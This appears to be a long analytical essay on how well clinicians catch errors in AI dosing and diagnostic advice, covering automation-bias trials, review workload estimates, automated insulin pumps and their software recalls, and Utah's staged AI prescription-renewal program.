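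The AI's suggestions clearly changed what doctors prescribed. On average, their doses differed from those of doctors without advice by 90 ml of fluid an hour and 0.05 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute. With an explanation added, the differences were 85 ml and 0.05 micrograms, so explaining the advice did not make it more influential. Colleagues' doses had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The experiment did not classify the AI's doses as safe or unsafe, so it can't show whether doctors would notice an unsafe one.

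In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. For each one, the doctor examined the patient, chose doses for the next hour, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change the doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

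The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves. Two of the six were extreme underdoses or overdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

| | Safe advice (152 cases) | Unsafe advice (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor would let it proceed | 71% | 17% |

The paper's summary gives a higher rejection rate for unsafe advice, 92%. That figure includes doctors who let the advice proceed but asked for a senior opinion. Counting them as having rejected the advice assumes that a senior colleague is available and would reject it.

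Doctors let through about one in six dangerous doses, even though the conditions should have made these doses easy to catch. The errors were extreme, the doctors were not rushed, and they knew that the AI had never been tested on patients. They had also chosen their own doses before they saw the advice.

The doctors also stopped a lot of safe advice. If only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 35 safe doses for every unsafe one. I doubt any clinic could stay that suspicious for long, and a less suspicious reviewer would presumably miss more unsafe doses.

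Nineteen of the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found that these doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe. They did not look noticeably more often at the explanations, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference, and they did not return to the chart or the monitor more often. This suggests that they recognized a bad dose mainly because it was far from the one they would have chosen. This comparison works for an extreme overdose, but not for an ordinary-looking dose that is wrong because of one kidney test.

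### Errors in advice from language models

The randomized trials with language models concern diagnosis, so they bear on dosing only indirectly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the advice for three of the cases.

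Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice was flawed in three of the six cases, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The scores appear to cover all six cases, so the drop on the three flawed ones was probably larger. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which would also make the measured effect smaller.

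All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training did not fully protect them from being misled by AI advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

Experience helps more reliably, at least in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers still did worse when the suggestion was wrong, rating 46% correctly compared with 82% when it was right.

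Experience made less difference among the intensive care doctors. Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%, which helped juniors stop or escalate about as many unsafe doses as seniors did, so juniors may need the option of a second opinion. When the nurse in the simulation argued for an unsafe recommendation, only two of the 38 doctors gave in, and both were junior.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied errors that arose in real consultations rather than ones planted by researchers. In 16 clinics in Kenya, staff could ask GPT-4o for comments on a patient's record and were free to ignore them. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and found potentially harmful advice in 115, most often an unsuitable drug and in six cases an unsafe dose. Clinicians fully adopted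 this advice in 25 cases, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48.

Of the harmful recommendations, 58% had some effect on the final record, even though clinicians made no changes in response to the model in 62% of all consultations. Most of the harmful advice raised only minor concerns, and follow-up found no patient who had come to harm. The clinicians' own first notes contained safety concerns in 547 records, almost five times as many records as the model's advice did. A later randomized trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, found no sign of harm and no significant benefit from a language model's help.

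AI drafts that a clinician can approve with a click may be riskier than AI comments that a clinician has to request. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a study of AI-written replies to patients, in which doctors on average missed the errors in two-thirds of the drafts that contained them.

### When reviewers reject good advice

A reviewer can also make the software's decisions worse. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for written cases. An expert panel had rated each drug for each case from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Two-thirds of the software's recommendations were correct, so the software acting alone would have scored 0.67.

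| Advice the clinician saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| Correct | 0.38 |
| Incorrect | 0.30 |
| Incorrect, with the patient details that supposedly led to it | 0.26 |

Overall, clinicians with advice scored the same as clinicians without it. Good advice barely improved their choices, while bad advice made them worse, and an explanation that looked specific to the patient may have made the bad advice more persuasive. Clinicians most familiar with machine learning followed the recommendations least, and their choices were slightly less accurate. They seem to have been more skeptical in general but no better at telling good advice from bad.

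Some forms of explanation may still help. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports a 2026 experiment in which radiologists did best when the model's output included step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. It can lead a clinician to approve an order that should have been stopped. It is in a sense the opposite of alert fatigue, in which a tired clinician dismisses a warning that should have stopped an order, though both save the effort of checking.

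The bias appears in treatment as well as diagnosis. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. The paper also cites a study in which false alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

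The problem is worse when errors are rare, because reviewers learn from experience that checking is a waste of time. If 1% of drafts are harmful, 99 out of 100 careful checks will find nothing harmful. In most of the experiments, 30% to 50% of the advice was wrong, so reviewers probably caught a larger share of errors than they would in a hospital whose software is nearly always right.

Time pressure matters because checking advice properly takes much longer than approving it. People also defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. A reviewer can see at a glance that 39 tablets is absurd, but may have to find last month's kidney test and the date of the last increase to see that 40 mg should have been 20 mg.

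High volume adds to the time pressure. A doctor can look up something about each draft when approving ten a day, but not when approving 200.

### Two hundred drafts a day

Suppose software drafts 200 dose changes a day for a large clinic. A doctor who took 90 seconds to review each one would need five hours. Ninety seconds is a reasonable guess, since the doctors in the 2023 dosing experiment took about 80 seconds per case. But the doctors in the eye-tracking study averaged 5.4 minutes per simulated patient, and at that pace the 200 drafts would take 18 hours. If the clinic allowed one hour a day for review, the doctor would have 18 seconds per draft.

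Correcting AI drafts may take doctors longer than writing replies to patients from scratch, according to an analysis of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Most dose changes are shorter than a reply, but a wrong one can take as long to investigate as a faulty draft.

The number of harmful changes that get through each day is

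$$H = N \times e \times (1 - c)$$

where $N$ is the number of drafts, $e$ is the share that are harmful and $c$ is the share of harmful drafts that the reviewer catches. The table uses 200 drafts and three catch rates from the experiments. These come from very different tasks, and the rate from Kenya counts harmful advice as caught only if the clinician did not act on it at all.

| Share of harmful drafts caught | 1% of drafts harmful | 4% harmful | 8% harmful |
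|---|---|---|---|
| 83% (simulated intensive care) | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 42% (clinics in Kenya) | 1.2 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 33% (replies to patients) | 1.3 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

Someone who knew only the software's error rate, or only the share of errors the reviewer catches, could misjudge the danger by a factor of four or more.

The two rates can also affect each other. Suppose an update cuts the share of harmful drafts from 4% to 2%, and the doctor, noticing fewer mistakes, checks less carefully, so the catch rate falls from 83% to 60%. The number of harmful drafts that get through then rises from 1.4 a day to 1.6. In this example, the update makes patients safer only if the catch rate stays above about 66%. A hospital should therefore measure the catch rate again after every major update.

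### Ways to organize the review

Having doctors approve every draft is the simplest arrangement, but also the one most exposed to fatigue and automation bias. A hospital could instead hide the software's dose until the doctor has entered their own, as the simulation did. A doctor who has already chosen 0.1 is likely to notice a recommendation of 0.6. However, no group in the simulation saw the advice first, so we can't tell from it how much this helped. The advice still influenced doctors, who changed their doses in 46% of cases after seeing it. Hiding the dose also removes most of the time saved, since the doctor has to do the whole task first.

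Reviewing a random sample takes much less time, but protects only the patients whose drafts are in the sample. It is mainly useful for measuring the software's error rate and noticing when it rises.

Reviewing only flagged cases lets doctors spend their time on the drafts most likely to be wrong. Deciding which cases to flag is difficult, because a program that recommends the wrong dose may also give a wrong estimate of its own certainty. A check by different software could help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models of different families. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points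 higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But they still examined every case, so the trial does not show what would happen if doctors skipped the ones with a green light.

Pharmacists also benefit from a second check. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* tested pharmacists in a mock medication check. They rejected 81% of wrong drugs when working alone and 96% when an AI that displayed its uncertainty also rejected the drug.

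The next table compares the arrangements for 200 drafts, of which four are harmful. I made up the catch rates and review times, apart from the 90 seconds. I assume the flagging software flags 20 drafts, including 70% of the harmful ones.

| Arrangement | Time per draft | Total time | Catch rate for reviewed drafts | Harmful changes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every draft | 90 seconds | 5 hours | 60% | 1.6 |
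| Choose a dose first, for every draft | 3 minutes | 10 hours | 80% | 0.8 |
| Review 20 drafts at random | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 80% | 3.7 |
| Review the 20 flagged drafts | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 80% | 1.8 |

On these assumptions, reviewing only the flagged drafts is nearly as safe as requiring sign-off on every draft and takes a fifth of the time. But if the software flagged only 30% of the harmful drafts, about three would get through undetected. Checking a small random sample of the unflagged drafts would reveal this problem, so the two methods work better together. Utah's prescription renewal program instead reduces human review in stages.

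### Google's test of asynchronous review

In asynchronous review, the software collects the information and a doctor decides later, without having been present. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with g-AMIE, a Google system built on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. It works in four steps:

1. One part of the system interviews the patient by text. It may not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment.
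2. A second part checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice.
3. A third part writes a structured note with the history, findings, likely diagnoses and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A doctor reads the note and the full transcript, edits the note and the draft message if necessary, and then either approves the message or arranges to contact the patient directly.

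Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario was run once with g-AMIE, once with a doctor who had only a few years of independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a doctor's supervision). None of the three was allowed to give advice. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and other doctors rated the results.

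| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first, after review | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a 12-minute review would replace a 20-minute consultation. The saving is useful, but 12 minutes is eight times as long as the review in the workload example. Doctors also took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's notes than the clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were wordier.

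The reviewing doctors approved 93% of g-AMIE's messages, but independent raters judged the doctors' decisions appropriate in only half of the cases, mostly because the doctors had not edited the notes properly. Their edits did not improve the diagnoses in 93% of scenarios and made them worse in 22%. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that a plan was right or that the review was thorough.

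The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human interviewers, who do not normally work under such a ban, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians. It also does not answer the main question about dosing, because the researchers planted no errors and so did not measure how often reviewers catch them. Treatment plans were also weaker than diagnoses. By an automated count, g-AMIE's plans covered only 38.5% of the next steps the scenarios called for, though the clinicians' plans covered fewer.

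### Blame or information

Arguably, sign-off mainly assigns blame. A clinic that gives a doctor 18 seconds per draft gets a name on each order but very little checking. If a patient is harmed, the developer can point out that a licensed professional approved the dose. Responsibility alone does not seem to produce careful review. Vedadi and colleagues told their reviewing doctors to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome, and the raters still faulted half of the decisions. Nobody in that study faced a real lawsuit, so actual liability might make doctors more careful, or it might only slow them down.

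A clinician can supply information that the software lacks, such as whether a patient on opioids is too drowsy or a patient on an antipsychotic is restless. More computing would not let the software infer those facts from a pain or symptom score.

I find this reply convincing only when the reviewer has access to such facts and time to look for them. A doctor who reads only the software's summary has the same incomplete information as the software and may not notice that anything is missing. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but it warns that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify. A summary that leaves out a patient's restlessness can read perfectly well, with no garbled words to alert the reviewer.

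The sign-off form can help, for example by requiring an answer about restlessness before an antipsychotic dose goes up. This takes longer than clicking "approve" and would reduce the number of drafts one doctor can handle.

A hospital can also test what its reviewers contribute. It could add a few harmful drafts for fictional patients to the daily queue and measure the share that reviewers reject, which would make errors a little less rare in the queue. It could also record why reviewers change real drafts. If they hardly ever cite a fact that was missing from the draft, their review probably adds little beyond a signature.

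## Insulin: automatic dose changes already in routine use

Automated insulin pumps change doses without a clinician approving each one. A pump that adjusts its rate every five minutes can make 288 changes a day, and reviewing each for 18 seconds would take a doctor almost an hour and a half a day per patient. Most international guidelines still recommend these pumps as standard care for type 1 diabetes, as Jendle, Garg and colleagues report in *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* (2025).

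Insulin lets the body take glucose (sugar) out of the blood. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin. People with type 2 diabetes respond to it poorly, and many eventually need injections. Too little insulin damages blood vessels and nerves over the years. It can also quickly lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening buildup of acids, especially in type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures and death. The right dose changes with meals, illness and exercise, so patients were already working out many of their own doses before pumps became automatic. The pump software mostly took over decisions from patients rather than doctors, which probably made doctors more willing to accept it.

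### How a pump adjusts the dose

An automated pump repeats the same few steps day and night.

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between the cells and sends a reading every few minutes.
2. The software predicts where glucose is heading. Control-IQ+, the software in one company's pumps, predicts it 30 minutes ahead, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared as World’s First and Only Tubeless AID*.
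3. The software compares the reading and the prediction with a target, then slightly raises or lowers the background flow of insulin.
4. If glucose is low or about to be, the pump slows or stops the flow until glucose recovers.
5. If glucose is too high, some newer pumps also give an extra dose automatically.

Most systems are "hybrid", which means that users still enter the carbohydrates in each meal and confirm the dose for it.

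The MiniMed 670G, which in 2016 became the first approved system of this kind, uses a standard method from engineering called proportional-integral-derivative control. In simplified form, the insulin rate $u$ at time $t$ is

$$u(t) = K_P\,e(t) + K_I\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_D\,\frac{de}{dt} - K_F\,I(t)$$

where $e$ is glucose minus the target, $I$ is the estimated insulin still active from earlier doses, and the $K$ values set the strength of each term. The first term responds to the current gap, the second to a gap that persists and the third to the speed of change. If glucose is above the target but falling fast, the third term is negative and can cancel the first. The last term deals with delay. Insulin under the skin keeps working for hours, so software that ignored earlier doses would raise the rate too soon, as the weekly symptom rule did.

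Each change is small. Suppose a pump delivers 1 unit of insulin an hour, and each unit lowers the person's glucose by 40 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). If a false reading doubles the rate for five minutes, the person gets an extra 0.08 units, which lowers glucose by about 3 mg/dL. If the sensor stays wrong for two hours, the excess is 2 units, which lowers glucose by 80 mg/dL. That drop could be dangerous, but a correct reading at any point during the two hours would stop the excess from growing.

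The designers also built in limits. The software cannot set its own glucose target. The 670G aims for 120 mg/dL, or temporarily 150, well above the 70 at which glucose counts as low, and newer pumps allow targets as low as 100. Users and clinicians enter the other settings, such as how much insulin to give per gram of carbohydrate. Pumps have a maximum delivery rate and a maximum single dose, and alarms warn of very high or low glucose. The software can also return control to the user. In the trial by Jendle and colleagues, the automatic mode ran 78% of the time in one group and 85% in the other.

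### Trials of automated pumps

The trial compared daily injections with the 670G and a later model that uses the same dosing software in 252 people. One of its main measures was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. Another trial tested a Tandem pump in 319 people with type 2 diabetes. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (Kitsios and Trakatelli, 2026) summarizes its results. In the table, a severe low is an episode of hypoglycemia in which the patient needed someone else's help.

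| | Type 1 trial | Type 2 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months | 13 weeks |
| Comparison group | Injections, with or without a glucose sensor | Usual injections or pump, with a sensor |
| Difference in HbA1c | -0.7 points, in people who began above 8% | -0.6 points |
| Severe lows with automation | 0 | 1 |
| Severe lows in the comparison group | 2 | 0 |

People in the type 1 trial who began with an HbA1c of 8% or less saw almost no change in it, but they benefited by having fewer lows. By the end they spent 2.8% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 7.5% for people on injections, a difference of more than an hour a day. The same software therefore corrected high glucose in one group and low glucose in the other, which a rule that can only raise doses could not do.

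The counts of severe lows are too small to show which treatment is safer. The injection group had two episodes, or 3.52 per 100 patient-years. The automated group had none in roughly 55 patient-years, but its true rate could still be as high as about 5.5 per 100, above the rate recorded for injections. The automated group also had the trial's only case of ketoacidosis. The paper's abstract mislabels its safety rates, but the results section is clear.

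Some people in the type 1 comparison group had no glucose sensor, so the sensor alone may explain part of the benefit. The type 2 trial better isolates the effect of automation because all its participants had a sensor. Several of the type 1 trial's authors work for Medtronic, which makes the pumps, and Medicine Today describes the type 2 trial as industry-sponsored.

In the type 2 trial, patients on the automated pump had better glucose control even though their average daily insulin dose fell from 95 to 87 units. Better timing of doses probably accounts for much of the improvement. Patients on the pump also gained an average of 2.4 kg, compared with 0.9 kg in the other group, a side effect that a glucose sensor can't detect.

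Fully automatic systems need no information about meals. Kitsios and Trakatelli describe a trial in which 28 adults with type 2 diabetes used one for eight weeks and their usual insulin for another eight. Their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 66% of the time with the automatic system and 32% with their usual insulin. The median insulin dose was about a quarter higher with the automatic system, but no one had severe hypoglycemia. In a similar trial with 26 people on dialysis, the only episode of severe hypoglycemia occurred while the dosing software was not running.

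### Software for injected insulin

Many people with type 2 diabetes inject a long-acting insulin once a day. Doctors start with a low dose, and someone has to raise it in steps until glucose before breakfast reaches the target. These increases often happen only at clinic visits three to six months apart, according to *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023).

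Nayak and colleagues gave 16 of 32 patients a smart speaker that adjusted their insulin dose at home for eight weeks. Patients spent about two minutes a day reporting their morning glucose and latest dose, and the speaker told them the next dose. AI handled the conversation, but fixed rules based on published guidelines set the doses. Each patient's clinician approved the starting dose, target range and steps in advance, but nobody approved the individual changes. Clinicians could follow the results online and change the rules or the dose, and did so once for each of four patients.

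Patients with the speaker had an average of 7.3 automatic dose changes, while those in usual care had 1.6 changes. After eight weeks, 81% of the speaker group had their glucose under control, compared with 25% of the usual-care group. The speaker group had 11 mild episodes of low glucose and the usual-care group had 10, with no severe episodes in either. The software cut the dose in response to the 11 in its group. A trial this small could easily miss a rare overdose. Usual care was also a weak comparison, because those patients saw a clinician only 1.3 times on average and their morning glucose rose. Nayak and colleagues suggested heart failure as a later use, and the company Updoc has since built an agent for it.

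The d-Nav device is a handheld glucose meter whose software can adjust insulin doses every week without a clinician's approval. *Automated Insulin Dosing Guidance to Optimize Insulin Management in Patients* (Bergenstal, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) reports a six-month trial of the device. In the trial, 93 patients used d-Nav with support from health professionals and 88 had the support alone (Physician's Weekly, 2019). HbA1c fell by 1.0 percentage points with d-Nav and 0.3 without it, and low blood sugar was about equally frequent in both groups, according to *Clinical and technical evidence* from NICE, which issues health guidance in England. Two of the trial's authors founded the company behind d-Nav. The company's service also employs its own clinicians to support patients (*Insulin therapy for type 2 diabetes*).

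In one hospital trial, an AI system recommended insulin doses, but doctors reviewed them each morning and had to approve every change before patients received it. The trial, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control in Patients* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in China to five days of doses either recommended by the AI or chosen by endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience.

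Patients in the AI group had blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 76.4% of the time, compared with 73.6% in the specialists' group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval -2.7 to 8.0), so the AI system was at least not much worse than the specialists. The patients ate standard hospital meals, and the trial excluded people with severe kidney, liver or heart disease, whose insulin doses can be harder to set.

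Doctors accepted 752 of the 760 recommendations. The glucose results suggest that most of the advice was good, but the trial included no deliberate errors, so it can't show whether the doctors would have caught a dangerous dose. It tested AI advice combined with a doctor's approval, and provides little evidence of what the approval added.

*Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* (Ying, Li and Chen, 2025) describes insulin software that learned its doses by reinforcement learning on a model of the patient. The software could try a dose on the model and get a result, whereas the sepsis program had only old records of what doctors had done.

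### What a written rule can do

Patients can also raise their own insulin dose by following a rule short enough to fit on a card. *Review of mobile applications for optimizing the follow-up care of patients* describes one such rule from a hospital in Singapore. Patients started at 10 units and applied the rule every three days.

| Average morning glucose | Change in daily dose |
|---|---|
| Above 180 mg/dL | Add 4 units |
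| 126 to 180 mg/dL | Add 2 units |
| 72 to 126 mg/dL | No change |
| Below 72 mg/dL | Subtract 4 units |

The rule has a step for lowering the dose, and it stops raising the dose at 0.6 units per kilogram of body weight, or 48 units for someone who weighs 80 kg. A patient whose glucose stayed above 180 would reach that limit after ten increases, or about a month. The same ten increases would take two and a half years if a doctor made them at quarterly appointments. In Singapore an app did the calculation, but most people could do it on paper.

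Two large trials compared patients who used such rules to adjust their own insulin with patients whose doctors adjusted it. Russell-Jones, Dauchy and colleagues (2019), in *Take Control*, assigned 631 people either to adjust their own dose every three or four days or to have a doctor do it. Bonadonna, Giaccari and colleagues (2020), in *Comparable efficacy with similarly low risk of hypoglycaemia*, ran a similar trial with 355 people new to insulin. Nurses taught the patients the rule and monitored how they applied it, without influencing the doses.

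| Trial | Length | Who approved each change | Result, compared with the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nayak and colleagues (smart speaker) | 8 weeks | Nobody | Glucose under control in 81%, against 25% |
| Bergenstal and colleagues (d-Nav) | 6 months | Nobody | HbA1c down 1.0 points, against 0.3 |
| Ying and colleagues (hospital AI) | 5 days | A doctor | 76.4% of time in range, against 73.6% |
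| Russell-Jones and colleagues (written rule) | 24 weeks | The patient | HbA1c down 0.97 points, against 0.84 |
| Bonadonna and colleagues (written rule) | 24 weeks | The patient | HbA1c down 1.60 points, against 1.49 |

Patients did slightly better than doctors in both trials, though in the second the difference could be due to chance. Severe low blood sugar was rare in the larger trial, affecting two people among those who set their own doses and one among the rest. The patients may have done better because they adjusted their doses more often. In the trial by Bonadonna and colleagues, patients made 2,126 changes (about 12 per person) and doctors made 1,679 (about 9 per person).

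The smart speaker's advantage looks much less impressive beside these results. The speaker did far better than usual care, but doses in usual care rarely changed. Patients with a rule on paper were only about 0.1 points ahead of those whose doctors adjusted doses every week or two, as they did for much of the written-rule trials. The hospital AI had no clear advantage over specialists who adjusted doses every day. The trials differ too much for an exact comparison, but frequent adjustment seems to matter more than sophisticated software. A speaker that reminds people to check their glucose every day may still help those who would lose a card with the rule written on it.

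Software may help more when doses are harder to work out. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* reports a 12-week trial of 84 people with type 1 diabetes who injected both mealtime and background insulin. Half received weekly advice from software that adapted to their results, and the rest used a non-adaptive calculator. The adaptive software lowered HbA1c by a further 0.40 points, though the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.75, and nobody had severe low blood sugar. An October 2026 review by Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, found only seven randomized trials of AI for insulin dosing, most of them in type 1 diabetes. The review describes the evidence as limited by small samples and short follow-up.

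### When the software failed

Trials of a few hundred people are unlikely to reveal rare software faults, which appear instead in recalls. Many of these recalls require a software update rather than the return of the device.

The worst single overdose could have come from leaving out the zero before a decimal point. According to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, the app's dose calculator ignored a decimal point if the user typed it first. Someone who entered ".2" for 0.2 units would see 2 units, and someone who entered ".20" could see 20. In the earlier example, 1.8 extra units would lower glucose by about 72 mg/dL, and 19.8 extra units could kill. A person who needs only 0.2 units is often a small child, for whom each unit has a much larger effect.

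This fault was in a step that a person had to confirm. The wrong number appeared on both the calculator and confirmation screens, and the pump delivered whatever the user approved. A limit based on the user's recent doses could have caught the error. In 2025 Insulet recalled its iPhone app over another decimal problem, in which the app did not recognize a comma as a decimal separator, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-2016-2025*.

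Most of the reported injuries came from pumps that stopped. Tandem's t:connect phone app, which lets users view the pump's data and control some functions, could crash and restart repeatedly. Each restart used the pump's Bluetooth connection, which could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut off. The app could therefore interrupt treatment without calculating a dose. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* adds that some users still had the problem after the first update, so Tandem released another one five months after the recall began.

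Tandem's small Mobi pump had two faults that stopped insulin delivery. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* describes one, in which the software wrongly detected a motor failure. The other led to a recall in November 2026. Pumps reported a blockage when there was none and suspended insulin until the user responded, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026).

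| Fault | What could happen | Devices affected | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 Android app ignored a decimal point | 10 to 100 times the intended dose | 28,919 | 2 |
| t:connect app drained the battery | Insulin stopped | 85,863 | 224 |
| Mobi pump detected a false motor failure | Insulin stopped | More than 17,700 | 4 |
| Mobi pump detected a false blockage | Insulin stopped | Not stated | 1,248 |

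The four notices list no deaths. The injury counts are a poor guide to the relative risk of each fault, because they depend on how long the fault lasted, how many people used the device and who filed a report. Still, 1,476 reported injuries involved faults that stopped insulin, and only two involved the decimal error.

An insulin pump can't safely withhold insulin for long, whereas with many other drugs, software could safely skip an uncertain dose and alert someone. Pump users usually take no long-acting insulin, so their glucose starts to rise soon after the flow stops, and someone who sleeps through the alarm may go without insulin for hours. The blockage detector was meant to protect patients but, like the order block in the Pennsylvania trial, could deprive them of treatment they needed. The FDA advises pump users to keep a backup supply of insulin.

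Other faults affected the automatic doses themselves. An FDA record describes Tandem software that could misjudge the glucose trend after a gap in the sensor's data if glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin. Another defect could trigger an unexpected correction dose in pumps paired with a particular sensor. The recall for that defect covered 122,958 pumps, according to PlainRecalls, a site that copies FDA records.

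### Which other drugs would suit automatic dosing

Insulin has several features that make automatic dosing safer. It acts fast, a sensor can measure its effect objectively every few minutes, and the pump can make a small change and soon undo it. Glucose readings also show both the drug's benefit and its most urgent danger, low blood sugar. A patient at 250 mg/dL needs more insulin and one at 50 mg/dL needs less, so the reading shows whether the patient has had too little or too much. A pain score or a depression questionnaire doesn't show whether a patient needs more of a drug or has already had too much.

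| | Insulin pump | Antidepressants | Opioids for pain | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until a change shows its effect | Minutes to hours | Weeks | Minutes to hours | Days |
| Usual measurement | Glucose sensor | Questionnaire | Patient's pain score | Blood-clotting test |
| Objective | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Shows the main danger of overdose | Yes | No | No | Mostly |
| A small increase is easy to undo | Yes | Slowly | Usually, if staff notice in time | Slowly |

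Antidepressants compare poorly with insulin on every row of the table. An insulin pump receives 288 glucose readings a day, and a weekly depression questionnaire would take five and a half years to provide as many. More frequent questionnaires would not help much, because the score does not separate side effects from symptoms of the illness, and raising the most common antidepressants above moderate doses adds little benefit. Software could still remind patients to take their tablets or alert a clinician when someone has not improved.

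Opioids act quickly enough for automatic dose changes, and software could withhold a dose when a sedation check or breathing monitor gave a warning. But raising the dose would still depend on the pain score, which is subjective, and a mistake could do serious harm. A patient who is too sedated to breathe properly can't call for help, whereas many people with low glucose feel shaky and can eat something sweet.

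Warfarin comes closest to insulin as a candidate for automatic dose changes. Doctors adjust it using a blood test that measures how slowly the blood clots, and one number shows whether the patient is at risk of a clot or of bleeding. Some patients test themselves at home. However, a change in dose takes days to show fully, and a patient on a stable dose may go weeks between tests. A rule like the one for injected insulin could work, with small steps, a minimum wait after each change and no increase without a recent result. The software would also need a list of the patient's other drugs, because a patient on a stable dose who starts the antibiotic from the San Francisco case can be at higher risk of bleeding well before the next scheduled test. In that case, the software should order an earlier test and alert a clinician.

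## Utah: AI prescription renewals with human review reduced in stages

Utah lets AI software help renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The list excludes warfarin, and the software may not change a dose. At first, a doctor approves every renewal. If the results are good enough, doctors later review renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually review only a sample. The state therefore has to decide how much evidence it needs before letting the software renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval.

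### The waivers and the pilots

Utah law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can suspend enforcement of a particular rule for one company's product if the agency that regulates the field agrees. According to the office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, a first test can last up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice. Each agreement must limit the size of the test, list safeguards and require reports that the office can audit. Patients can still sue if they are harmed, and federal law, including medical device law, still applies.

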